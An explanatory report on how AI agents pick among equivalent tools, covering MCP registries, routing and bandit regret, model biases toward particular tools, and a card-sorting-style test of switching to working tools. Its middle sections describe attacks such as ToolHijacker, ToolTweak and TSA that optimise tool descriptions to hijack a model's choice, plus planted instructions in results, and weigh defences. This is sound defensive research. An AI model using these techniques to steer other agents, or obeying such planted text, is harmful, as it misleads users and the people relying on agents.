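# How AI agents choose among tools and data sources that may be slow, unreliable or manipulated

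## What makes choosing among equivalent tools hard?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools, updates its memory, checks the outcome and repeats. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts calculators, scientific simulators and whole desktop computers as tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software, rather than the model, sends the message and returns the answer as text, which the model reads before its next step.

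Suppose a user asks such an agent when the last ferry leaves an island on Sunday. The agent needs a web search, and it can get one from three providers, the parties or services that answer a call. Call them A, B and C. They are equivalent tools because all three take a line of text and are supposed to return a list of pages with extracts, but one may still be faster, steadier or more accurate than another. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) studies this arrangement with the live services Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo, which can each answer the same search call but differ in speed and in how useful their answers are.

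### One call, three decisions

The agent has to decide what kind of tool the question needs. It might have a calendar, a database of hotel prices and a web search, or it might try to answer from the model's own knowledge. The model chooses by reading tool descriptions, which consist of the name, text and input format that each tool's provider publishes. Many of these descriptions now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools on servers. The AI company Anthropic announced it in November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*.

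*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes three roles in the Model Context Protocol. The host is the application that contains the model, the server is the program that offers the tools, and a client inside the host maintains the connection to each server. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the name, description and input format of each available tool. The model reads these and chooses a tool. The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, and passes the result to the model.

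Developers can find servers through a registry, a catalogue with a short record for each server. The MCP project opened an official one in September 2025. Its launch post, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes the records as self-reported by the servers' maintainers, so a listing is weak evidence of quality. Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the registry's staff remove malware, spam and servers that do not function, but keep low-quality and buggy servers, servers with security holes, and servers that do the same thing as others.

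Many tools do the same job as another tool. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) extracted about 1.3 million tools from the source code of public MCP servers and grouped them by function. By its count, 98.5% of the tools have at least one alternative, and eighteen tools send an email through Gmail. The marketplaces where people look for servers do not show which tools could replace one another. However, the 98.5% figure overstates how many tools have an equivalent. Some tools in the same group take different input formats, so an agent could not always send the same request to another tool unchanged, and when the paper checked a sample of pairs from the same group, 85% were comparable.

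After choosing web search, the model also chooses among A, B and C if they appear as separate entries in its tool list. It bases this choice on their descriptions. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the Model Context Protocol specification advises the client to add a prefix so that the model can tell them apart. If A, B and C share a single entry called `web_search`, the choice is made by a router, which is software that decides which provider receives a call once the agent has chosen the kind of tool.

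Chu and colleagues describe commercial routers such as Portkey and LiteLLM as relying on priority lists, fallbacks and cooldowns. In the ferry case, the router would try A, switch to B if A fails, and avoid A for a while after a failure. These rules keep calls going through when a provider is down, but they take almost no account of whether A's answers are any good. Within a provider, a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic, may make another choice that the agent can't see. The project's July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that any request can now reach any copy of a server behind a load balancer, so two calls to A may reach different computers.

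Then A returns a page with a timetable that lists the last boat at 18:40, and the agent must decide whether to accept it. It can give the user that time, search again in other words, ask B as well, or say that it does not know. Every extra check costs money and takes time, but a wrong answer may strand the user on the island. MCP helps a little, since a tool may publish an output schema, which describes the format of its results, and the client can check each result against it. This check catches a missing field but not a wrong departure time in the right format. Accepting a bad result can also affect later tasks. If the agent keeps a record of how its tools perform, it will count the wrong time as a success for A and use that record the next time it chooses a provider.

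### Slow, wrong, misleading or strategic

How hard it is to choose among equivalent tools depends on what, if anything, is wrong with them. A tool may be slow or unavailable because its machines are overloaded or its owner has stopped maintaining it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) documents servers in public directories that only timed out or returned error codes. An agent can detect these problems immediately by measuring the delay, known as latency, or by receiving an error code. MCP reports faulty requests, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, separately from failures inside the tool, such as a rejected date. The model can often correct failures of the second kind before it tries again.

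An error code doesn't always mean that the requested action failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts that occur after the server has begun or even finished the action. Retrying a search after such a timeout is harmless, but retrying a ferry booking may buy a second ticket.

A has a different problem. It answers quickly and in the right format, but with last winter's timetable. This is a silent failure, in which a call returns a result that looks normal but is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, separates loud failures, which an agent can read from an error, from quiet ones, which it has to infer, and gives the example of a stored value that is out of date but still has the correct type. *RITE* (2026) lists other forms, including altered numbers and items swapped for near-duplicates. *Verified Tool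 Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* points out that even HTTP 200, the standard code for success, can accompany a result with part of the data missing.

The response itself may show no sign of such a failure. The agent may find out later, if another source contradicts A or the user complains, or it may never find out. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists contradictory evidence and unsupported conclusions among the implicit signs of failure. Both A and B are degraded tools, meaning tools that have become slow, unavailable or less accurate without anyone intending it.

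C could be adversarial, meaning that its maker or an intruder has shaped its description or behaviour to mislead the agent. Its description might promise official timetables from every ferry company when it has none, or its results might contain a planted instruction to book through a particular site. MCP does not prevent the false promise because, as Shen and colleagues note, the description is free text that the protocol does not validate. They also list the "rug pull", in which a server passes an initial audit and changes its behaviour afterwards. Although the agent can read the description from the start, it cannot see the intention behind it and may never discover a well-made deception.

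C may also be trying to save money, without being broken or hostile. A strategic provider pursues its own profit and adapts its service to how others measure it. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) analyses companies that sell access to AI models, which an agent may call like any other tool. When a customer wants the expensive model, the company can secretly send some requests to a cheaper one and keep the difference. The expensive model sometimes gives poor answers too, so the customer cannot tell from a poor answer which model produced it. Economists use the term moral hazard for cases like this, where one party pays for effort it cannot observe.

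For the ferry question, C might search a large, costly index on some requests and a small, cheap one on the rest. If the large index misses one question in ten and the small one misses two in ten, the agent can't tell from a single miss which index C used. The agent could distinguish them over a long run of results if C's behavior didn't change, so it would find out only late, and perhaps never.

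*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, sorts faults into infrastructure trouble, defective data that comes without an error code, and adversarial content. These classes nearly match slow, wrong and misleading tools. Understandably, there is no separate class for the strategic provider, because a single bad answer from one looks like other defective data. Telling them apart requires looking at the pattern across many calls and how it changes when somebody starts to measure.

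### Learning only from the tool that answered

Suppose the router in front of A, B and C tries to learn from experience. When it sends the ferry question to A, it sees what A returns but not what B or C would have returned. Choosing repeatedly among options with only this partial feedback is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of three machines has to spend coins on the two worse ones to learn that they are worse. The router could call all three providers for every question and compare the results, but it would then pay for three calls to get each answer.

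Regret is the reward lost by comparison with always using the best single option. Write μ* for the average reward per call from the best provider, and μ(t) for the average reward from whichever provider the router calls at step t. After T calls,

regret = T × μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

Suppose that provider A answers 90% of questions correctly, B 80% and C 60% (invented figures). Over 300 questions, a router that always called A would get 270 right answers on average. One that rotated evenly among the three would get 90 + 80 + 60 = 230, a regret of 40. A more sensible router might try each provider ten times and then stay with the leader. The thirty trials would produce 23 right answers, compared with 27 from A alone, a regret of only 4. But ten trials per provider are too few to identify the best one reliably. About one time in six, B will by chance give more right answers than A, and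 a router that then settled on B for the remaining 270 questions would lose another 27 right answers. It would be unlikely to detect the mistake, because calls to B provide no information about A.

The arithmetic makes the router's task look easier than it is in several ways. It assumes that every answer is marked right or wrong. In the setting of Chu and colleagues, latency is known when the response arrives, but the quality score comes later from an automatic evaluator, because the correct answers aren't available while the agent is working. If the evaluator cannot recognise that last winter's timetable is out of date, the router learns from a wrong score. The fixed figures of 90, 80 and 60 also leave out providers that deteriorate or adapt to how the router scores them. The best single option is also a modest standard. If A is best for timetables and B for news, a router that chose well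 for each question would do better than one that always called A.

### Five kinds of evidence

An agent can use more than its own record of past calls to judge a tool. Five kinds of evidence bear on a tool's quality, and each can be misleading.

1. The tool description: its author often gains when the agent picks the tool, and can promise more than the tool delivers.
2. Past results: they cover only the tools that the agent has already called, and they count every wrong answer that nobody noticed as a success.
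3. Probes, which are requests that the agent sends to learn about a tool and not to get the user's work done, such as a question about a ferry whose departure time it already knows: a provider that recognises a probe can answer it with care and serve everyone else cheaply.
4. Agreement with other sources: A and B may give the same time because both copied the same outdated page, a weakness that *Three Ceilings* (2026) also reports, second-hand, for AI models that check one another's work after learning from shared data.
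5. Other users' ratings, which marketplaces built on the MCP Registry may add to its records, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation: one party can inflate them through many fake accounts, known as Sybil identities, and honest users may praise a tool whose errors they never noticed.

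## How do language models pick a tool from its description, and who can steer them?

An agent with three web search tools can show its model all three descriptions. Thousands of descriptions would not fit into the amount of text that a model can read at once, so agents with large tool libraries choose in two steps, retrieval and selection. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out these steps formally.

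### From a library of tools to one call

A program called a retriever makes a shortlist. It turns the user's request into a list of numbers, does the same with each tool's name and description, and compares the lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common measure is cosine similarity, which for a request q and a tool document d is

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

Here q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The retriever keeps the k tools with the highest scores. The agent's software then pastes their names and descriptions into the model's prompt along with the request, and the model replies with the name of one tool. In most of the tests in *Quantitative Certification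 of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025), the retriever cuts 300 tools down to ten.

Suppose the shortlist has room for only two of the three ferry searches (the scores are invented). A and B are described as general web searches and score 0.61 and 0.58. C is described as having official ferry timetables and scores 0.83. C ranks first and B is left off the shortlist, even though C has no timetables.

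The retriever compares texts and the model reads what the provider wrote, so neither step takes into account how well a tool works. A search tool that failed on half of its calls yesterday has the same description today. Quality affects the choice only if somebody measures it and feeds the result into one of the two steps, for instance by showing a success rate beside each description or setting a rule that removes failing tools from the library. A provider can also write "99% accurate" into its description, and the model can't tell that figure from a measured one.

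### Favourites among equivalent tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model spreads its calls evenly across five tools that can all do the job when it knows nothing about their quality. They took real services from the marketplace RapidAPI and built ten clusters of five that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or turning an address into coordinates. They wrote 100 requests per cluster and gave each request to each of seven models five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. This produced 500 choices per cluster for each model.

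Their measure of bias is the total variation distance from an even split. If a cluster has K services and the model gives service i a share P(i) of its choices,

bias = ½ × [ |P(1) − 1/K| + … + |P(K) − 1/K| ].

The result is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If five services receive 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the choices, the bias is ½ × (0.40 + 4 × 0.10) = 0.40. A model that always called the same service would score 0.80, the maximum. Blankenstein and colleagues apply the same formula to positions in the list to measure how much a model favours services because of where they appear.

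Every model was biased towards particular services and particular places in the list. The service bias ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the position bias from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. Blankenstein and colleagues average the two into an overall score, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. These scores are high, since a model that ignored the request and called the same service every time would score only 0.40, the average of 0.80 for service and 0 for position.

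A service's position in the list generally mattered more when a model had only a weak preference among the services. Preferences were strong in the geocoding cluster, where all the models sent most of their calls to a single service, and weaker in the language-identification cluster, where they spread their calls more evenly. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of order by offering two tools with identical descriptions and inputs. GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the first tool in 80.2% of cases and to the second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never made a correct call to the second.

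Blankenstein and colleagues correlated the models' choices across all clusters and found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 model also tended to prefer and neglect the same services. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, an older model trained for tool use, had different preferences. A provider that one popular model rarely picks is therefore likely to lose calls from several others too, and a second model's choice is a less independent check on the first than it may appear.

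To find out where the preferences come from, Blankenstein and colleagues tested how well seven features of each service predicted its share of calls. The best predictor was how closely the wording of the description matched the wording of the request, but a linear model with all seven features explained less than 40% of the variation. They then scrambled or swapped parts of the text and measured how far the choices moved, using the same distance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling all descriptions and input notes moved the choices by 0.45, scrambling only the favourite's description by 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services by 0.34. Changing names had smaller and less predictable effects. Some preference survived even when names, descriptions and input notes were all gibberish, so the models' choices did not depend only on what the text meant.

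Familiarity also affects which tool a model picks. The same team trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens (pieces of words) full of material about one language-identification service. That service's share of the calls in its cluster rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with nearly all of the gain in the first third of the training, though it never became the favourite. A service that people often discuss online may therefore start with an advantage unrelated to its answers.

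### What a sentence in the description can do

Faghih and colleagues then changed only the description. They took requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use in which each request comes with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position, for 516 cases in all.

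The strongest single edit added a sentence describing the tool as the best for the purpose and asking the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then made correct calls to the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and to its unedited twin in 10.5%, a ratio of about seven to one. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were almost identical. Across ten models, tools with this kind of assertive sentence beat their twins by 81.8% to 7.3%. The effect of other edits depended more on the model. A statement that the tool was actively maintained gave it a lead of more than four to one with GPT-4.1 but less than two to one with Qwen. Adding the name of a well-known company or person raised the tool's use by 9% to 44% with GPT-4.1 but hardly at all with Qwen.

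The steering did no damage in these tests because both tools were the same. GPT-4.1 completed about as many requests correctly with the edited tool in the list as without it. Steering would do damage if the tool with the boastful description were the worse one, and nothing in the mechanism prevents that.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent influence on which RapidAPI services the models chose, which appears to conflict with Faghih and colleagues' findings. The most likely explanation is that ordinary providers write mild advertising, whereas Faghih and colleagues wrote sentences telling the model directly what to do. Models may respond much more strongly to a direct request than to small differences in tone between honest descriptions.

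GPT-4.1 is no longer a recent model, so its weakness for exaggerated tool descriptions may not carry over to newer ones. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) placed decoys, which they call canaries, among twelve ordinary tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases. Each decoy has one of four flaws: it returns stale data, as its description discloses; it requires a key that the agent does not have; it works for only one city; or its description exaggerates what it can do. Eight models attempted 120 tasks three times in each of three conditions, one of which had no decoys.

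In the main condition, the average share of calls that went to decoys was 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most decoys had little effect on the six commercial models, but these models chose the decoy with an inflated claim in an average of 21.6% of the tasks where it appeared, and GPT-4.1 did so in 57.9%. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, for example, GPT-4.1 chose an "advanced" converter over the plain one. When Anand and Chattaraj toned down the claim, GPT-4.1's rate fell to 49.2%, so the exaggeration accounted for part of the effect.

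The experiment is a better measure of how much boastful descriptions sway models than of the harm they cause. Anand and Chattaraj count choosing the advanced converter as a mistake because the task did not need its extra features, but nothing the model could read showed that it would convert miles any worse. Their conclusion that a company's cheaper model can be the safer one also has weak support. It depends on the gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.9%, and the margins of error overlap. But the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-4.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

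### Attackers who write for the model

A provider that wants more calls can search for the most persuasive description, and three attacks automate that search. Shi and colleagues call theirs ToolHijacker. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider competing for business in a marketplace. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, October 2026) presents the newest of the three, TSA. In all of them, the attacker controls only the text that describes their own tool, but the attacks make quite different assumptions about what else the attacker knows.

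| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker, Shi and colleagues | The kind of task to capture and the platform's public guidelines for describing tools | The other tools, the retriever, the model, the size of the shortlist and the users' exact wording |
| ToolTweak, Sneh and colleagues | Every competing tool, statistics on how often agents choose each one, and a sample of users' requests | Possibly which model the agents use |
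| TSA, Dai and colleagues | The MCP specification, common patterns of use and a collection of public tools | The agent's model, its instructions, the users' requests and the exact list of tools |

ToolTweak is the simplest of these attacks. One language model proposes a new name and description for a tool, the attacker measures how often the agent's model chooses it, and the first model uses that rate to make its next proposal. This repeats for ten rounds by default. Sneh and colleagues compare the process to online sellers testing their own product pages. They tested it on ten tasks, each with five equivalent tools, so an even split would give each tool 20%. The manipulated tool's average share rose to 81.6% with DeepSeek, 73.6% with GPT-OSS, 50.7% with Grok 3 Mini, 48.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 45.9% with Qwen 2.5 and 34.0% with Llama 3.1.

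The 81.6% comes from the most susceptible of six models and counts only the best round for each tool, which somewhat overstates the attack's effect. Sneh and colleagues also tested a fixed persuasive passage, adapted from Faghih and colleagues, which they added to each description without optimising it. This passage beat ToolTweak on five of the six models and reached 89.5% with Grok. An attacker who could see the whole market therefore gained little from that knowledge, at least on these models.

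The ToolHijacker attack works without any feedback from its target. The attacker builds a replica of the target system, with invented requests, invented competing tools, and their own retriever and model, and uses it to refine the malicious tool's description. The attacker designs one part of the description to get the tool onto the retriever's shortlist and the other to get the model to choose it. Shi and colleagues tested the attack on eight models and four retrievers. When the replica used Llama-3.3-70B and the real target was GPT-4o, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.43% of the time on MetaTool, a public set of tool-choice problems. The tool reached the retriever's shortlist every time.

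ToolHijacker's descriptions contain blunt commands to choose the tool, which is a drawback for the attacker. Dai and colleagues therefore optimised the malicious tool's description both to make the model choose it and to read as naturally as the description of the honest tool it imitates. Their method records which versions worked and which failed, and a small language model learns from the contrast. It takes about four and a half minutes per task and also runs entirely against a replica.

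In tests with tools collected from real MCP platforms, the model used to develop TSA's descriptions chose the tool TSA was promoting in 88.65% of cases when ten tools were listed and 80.14% when twenty were. The descriptions also worked on models that weren't used to develop them, with success rates of 92.13% on GPT-5 and 75.18% on Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5 was also susceptible to much cruder methods. On MetaTool, it chose a tool 76.59% of the time when a conspicuous tag called the tool's description important.

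These success rates should be compared with chance. If a list of ten tools holds one honest tool for the job and one malicious copy, a model choosing blindly between the two would pick the copy half the time, so 92% is well above the 50% baseline. The figure of about 40% that Dai and colleagues report for an earlier attack built on advertising phrases is no better than chance. In a harder test, where three honest tools could serve the request, TSA succeeded 75.88% of the time, compared with 25% for blind choice among the four. The main tests also put the malicious tool directly into the list that the model reads, whereas someone attacking an agent with a large library would also have to get the tool past the retriever.

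Together with the decoy results, this suggests that more capable models have become better at ignoring crude boasts in some cases but not others, and that they can still be swayed by optimised wording. However, GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.2, and none of these papers includes a test of TSA on the Claude models that resisted decoys best.

### Certifying the choice of tool

A success rate measured against one attack does little to predict the result of another. Yeon and colleagues instead calculate a bound with a statistical guarantee. Their method, now called LLMCert-T, was previously called ToolCert and CATS. According to its abstract, the earlier conference version, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, gives a lower bound on accuracy, whereas LLMCert-T gives an upper bound on how often the agent makes an acceptable choice.

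A single trial works as follows. The tester takes a user's request and lets a language model invent five competing tools, which exist only as names, descriptions and input formats. They join the 300 genuine ones, the retriever makes its shortlist of ten, and the agent's model chooses. The generator then learns which tool the agent chose, and replaces its five inventions with five new ones for the next round. After R rounds the trial counts as a success only if the agent chose an acceptable tool every single time. In symbols, with J(r) equal to 1 for an acceptable choice in round r and 0 otherwise,

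Z = J(1) × J(2) × … × J(R).

The tester repeats this n = 1,000 times and counts the successes, S. The upper bound is the value of p for which

P(at most S successes in n trials, if each succeeds with probability p) = 0.05.

If the true success rate were above the upper bound, the chance of seeing so few successes would be less than 5%. For example, about 180 successes in 1,000 trials give an upper bound of about 0.20, so we can say with 95% confidence that this agent succeeds in at most a fifth of such trials.

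When competing tools posed as more authoritative than the genuine ones, for instance by calling themselves "official", the bound fell from 0.81 before any were added to 0.50 after one round, 0.30 after five and 0.20 after ten.

The first is the scoring rule, which fails a whole trial for one bad choice, so more rounds mean more chances to fail. An agent that chose well 85% of the time, independently in each round, would get through ten rounds in only about 20% of trials (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). In the published figures, by contrast, about half of the trials failed in the first round, and the bound then fell by only about a tenth per round up to the tenth. Some requests seem easy to hijack immediately, while others can go many rounds without being hijacked.

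The second is adaptation, because each new set of competitors builds on what the agent has just chosen. To measure its effect, Yeon and colleagues also ran a generator that made the same number of attempts without seeing the agent's choices. This lowered the bound to 0.37, compared with 0.20 with feedback. They conclude that feedback drives most of the gap between the clean and the hostile setting. By their reported figures, however, feedback accounts for only 0.17 of the total fall of 0.61 in this test, and the generator without feedback accounts for the other 0.44.

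Flooding the library with near-copies of the right tool worked as well as making invented tools look authoritative. The retriever left every acceptable tool off its shortlist in 21% of trials at one round and 89% at ten, and the bound again ended at 0.20. Repairing the shortlist does not solve the problem. When Yeon and colleagues forced the correct tool onto the list in the test with authoritative competitors, the bound rose only to 0.43, and the model still chose an invented tool in most trials.

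An upper bound of 0.20 on the success rate shows, within the statistical confidence, that the agent does badly under these conditions. A company that wanted to show its agent was safe would need a lower bound, because the true rate could lie anywhere below an upper one. The guarantee covers one agent, one retriever and one way of inventing competitors, and a cleverer way of inventing them could push the success rate further down. It also depends on an automatic judge of what counts as acceptable, which agreed with human reviewers in 93% of 200 audited cases. Yeon and colleagues report bounds only for small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 0.20 is not an estimate for the largest commercial models.

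The all-or-nothing rule suits tools that do something irreversible, such as booking a ferry ticket. For a search the agent can repeat, the rule makes the agent look worse than a user would find it.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest measure is to shuffle the list of tools before each choice. This takes almost no computation and spreads the advantage of being listed first across all the tools, but a model that prefers a particular tool will still pick it wherever it appears.

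Paraphrasing goes further by having another language model rewrite every description before the agent's model sees it, which can remove a sentence that urges the model to call the tool. Sneh and colleagues report that this spreads choices more evenly among similar tools, though they regard the underlying weakness as unsolved. This requires an extra model call for each description, and another whenever a provider changes its text, which an MCP server can do after a user has approved it. A rewrite may also lose an important detail, such as the unit of a price or the region that a timetable covers. A faithful paraphrase also preserves false statements, so C's description would still contain its false promise of official timetables from every ferry company.

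A perplexity filter looks for odd text. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a passage: if the model gave the n tokens of a text the probabilities p(1) to p(n), then

perplexity = [p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)]^(−1/n).

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model assigns each of its tokens a probability of one in twenty. Strings that a computer has optimised character by character often have far higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so the filter rejects them. The filter fails when a language model writes the attack, because the result is ordinary prose. Shi and colleagues tested a version that scores a description window by window, and it missed 85.71% of the malicious descriptions written by a language model, at a setting that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter raised the bound for authoritative-looking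 competitors only from 0.20 to 0.23. TSA defeats such filters by design, because its optimiser targets a perplexity below that of the honest description. An operator who tightened the threshold would also reject honest tools with terse or technical descriptions.

Detectors that look for manipulation directly do no better against the newest attack. Dai and colleagues tried five of them, and the best flagged 4.25% of TSA's descriptions. One of the five, based on a language model, caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions, which use blunt commands. When people ranked six descriptions from most to least suspicious, they found TSA's and the honest one about equally suspicious, with average ranks of 4.00 and 4.03. Many programs show the user a tool's description and ask for approval before the call, but this offers little protection against this kind of attack.

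Two further defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to treat outside text as data rather than instructions. ToolHijacker still succeeded in up to 99.71% of cases against StruQ. SecAlign was the most effective of the five measures that Yeon and colleagues tried against authoritative-looking competitors, and it raised the bound to 0.30. Against floods of near-copies, the best measure was a retriever that removes duplicates and look-alike characters, with a bound of 0.45. The results may be weak partly because a model needs descriptions to choose a tool and so cannot ignore everything in them.

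Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model filter the list for every tool that can do the job, then having ordinary software pick one of these at random. In their tests on honest descriptions, with Qwen3-14B as the filter, 99.6% of the tools it kept were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of the suitable ones. When only two tools on the list were suitable, it kept 77.2%, so it sometimes excluded a suitable provider altogether. The method made GPT-4.1 mini's choices far more even, although one weather service still received fewer calls than its share. If an attacker writes a persuasive description for a malicious tool, the method should reduce that tool's share of calls to that of any other suitable tool, provided that the description doesn't also mislead the filter.

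Spreading calls evenly is fair to providers, but it serves the user only when the tools are equally good. In the earlier example, spreading 300 calls evenly over A, B and C produced 40 fewer right answers than always calling A. If the model had happened to choose A most often, the rule would have raised C's share of the calls. It also rewards a provider for listing the same tool several times, since each copy gets its own share.

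## Do agents notice when a tool stops working?

When a search tool breaks halfway through a long session, its description stays the same, so an agent can detect the failure only from the results of its calls and must then change what it does. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, measured how well agents do this when they have several groups of equivalent tools and the group that works changes without notice.

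### A card-sorting test with tools

Ye's design comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s. A person sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number, and is told only whether each placement is right. Once the person has worked out the rule, the experimenter changes it without saying so. Some people keep sorting by the old rule long after it has stopped working, an error psychologists call perseveration.

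Ye's version replaces the cards with tools for arranging meetings. On each turn, a simulated user asks the agent to find a time when certain people can meet and to draft an email about it without sending it. Fifteen tools can look up free slots, and all take the same inputs. They are split into three groups of five, A, B and C, and only one group works at a time. Working tools return a normal result, and the others return only a failure message. The agent can therefore see every failed call, but it isn't told when the working group changes.

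Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. At turn 40 the test software saves the session and continues it in three ways: the working group is A again, still B, or C, which has never worked before. The A and C continuations each split into three again at turn 65 and run to turn 90. The B continuation serves as a control. All three share the same first 40 turns, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the change in which group works. Ye ran the whole tree 16 times for each of four models inside Hermes Agent, an open-source harness (the software that gives a model its tools and records the session).

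Ye calculates a target share, s, for the turns that follow each possible shift. It is the fraction of slot-lookup calls that go to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the shares along a path:

accuracy = s(1) × s(2) × … × s(K).

Task completion is a more lenient measure because failed calls don't count against the agent. A turn is complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools the request needs (such as a time-zone check), and does nothing forbidden (such as sending the email).

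### Who found the working group

The table gives results for turns 41 to 65. The last column covers all the stretches after a possible shift and gives the share in which the agent called the same set of groups on every turn.

| Model | Completion if B carries on | Completion if A returns | Completion if C takes over | Share of calls to C after it takes over | Stretches with one fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
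| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 40% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 17% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 23% | 66% |

Every model did worst when C, the never-used group, took over. GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, because it usually called C while continuing to call the other groups. It called all three groups in about half of those turns. Gemini didn't call C in 57% of them. When A had returned at turn 40 and C took over only at turn 65, GPT-5.5 completed 69% of its turns, barely more than MiMo's 68%, while DeepSeek fell to 44% and Gemini to 23%.

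The models that missed C did so for different reasons. DeepSeek had clearly settled on B before turn 40 in 12 of its 16 runs, and Gemini in 10. When these runs later left out C, they went back to B almost every time, which psychologists call perseveration. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so it had trouble forming a habit at all. Ye also ran Claude Opus 4.8 six times on one path. It completed 99% of turns after the shift to C, again by calling other groups as well.

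Two transcripts give examples of misses. In a DeepSeek run, the agent had stuck with A from the start despite both shifts. At turn 41 it called two A tools, noted that everything had failed, and drafted an email proposing an afternoon slot it had picked up from the time-zone tool, although the user had asked for a morning. In a MiMo run, the agent took the failure message to mean that nobody was free that morning, and wrote to ask for another day.

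The bare failure message may have been too vague, since MiMo misread it. Ye tried a clearer message, which said the tool was temporarily unavailable, with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. Accuracy hardly changed, but this check covered only five GPT-5.5 runs and four DeepSeek runs, and it left out MiMo. The word "temporarily" also gives an agent some reason to try the same tool again later.

### Is it a mistake to call several groups?

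The accuracy score counts every call outside the working group against the agent. An agent that calls all three groups once on every turn completes every turn, but only 1/3 of its calls after each shift go to the working group, so its accuracy over three shifts is 1/27, or about 0.04. An agent that stays with one group until a call fails, then tries the others within the same turn, also completes every turn. It wastes at most two calls per shift and scores at least (25/27)³ ≈ 0.79. Over those 75 turns, the first agent makes 225 calls and the second makes at most 81. If a call costs a tenth of a cent, the first agent costs only about 14 cents more, despite the large gap in accuracy.

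Calling everything at once can be quicker, since the agent doesn't have to wait for one tool to fail before trying the next. It is a poor habit when calls are expensive or a provider limits the number of calls. Ye accepts much of this, and recommends separately reporting task completion, use of the working group and the number of groups called.

The same problem affects Ye's most dramatic result. Ye added an instruction telling the agent to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, to switch groups as soon as a tool failed, and to avoid mixing groups within a turn. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74, but the instruction made little difference to Gemini (0.25 without it, 0.32 with it) or MiMo (0.13 and 0.15). Because the instruction forbids the mixing that the score penalises, much of GPT-5.5's gain shows only that it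 followed the instruction. Its ability to find a working tool improved far less, with the share of turns in which it missed C altogether falling from 18% to zero. That share fell from 36% to zero for DeepSeek and rose from 34% to 44% for MiMo. Ye tested the instruction in only eight runs per model, and four models are too few to tell whether general capability explains which ones benefited.

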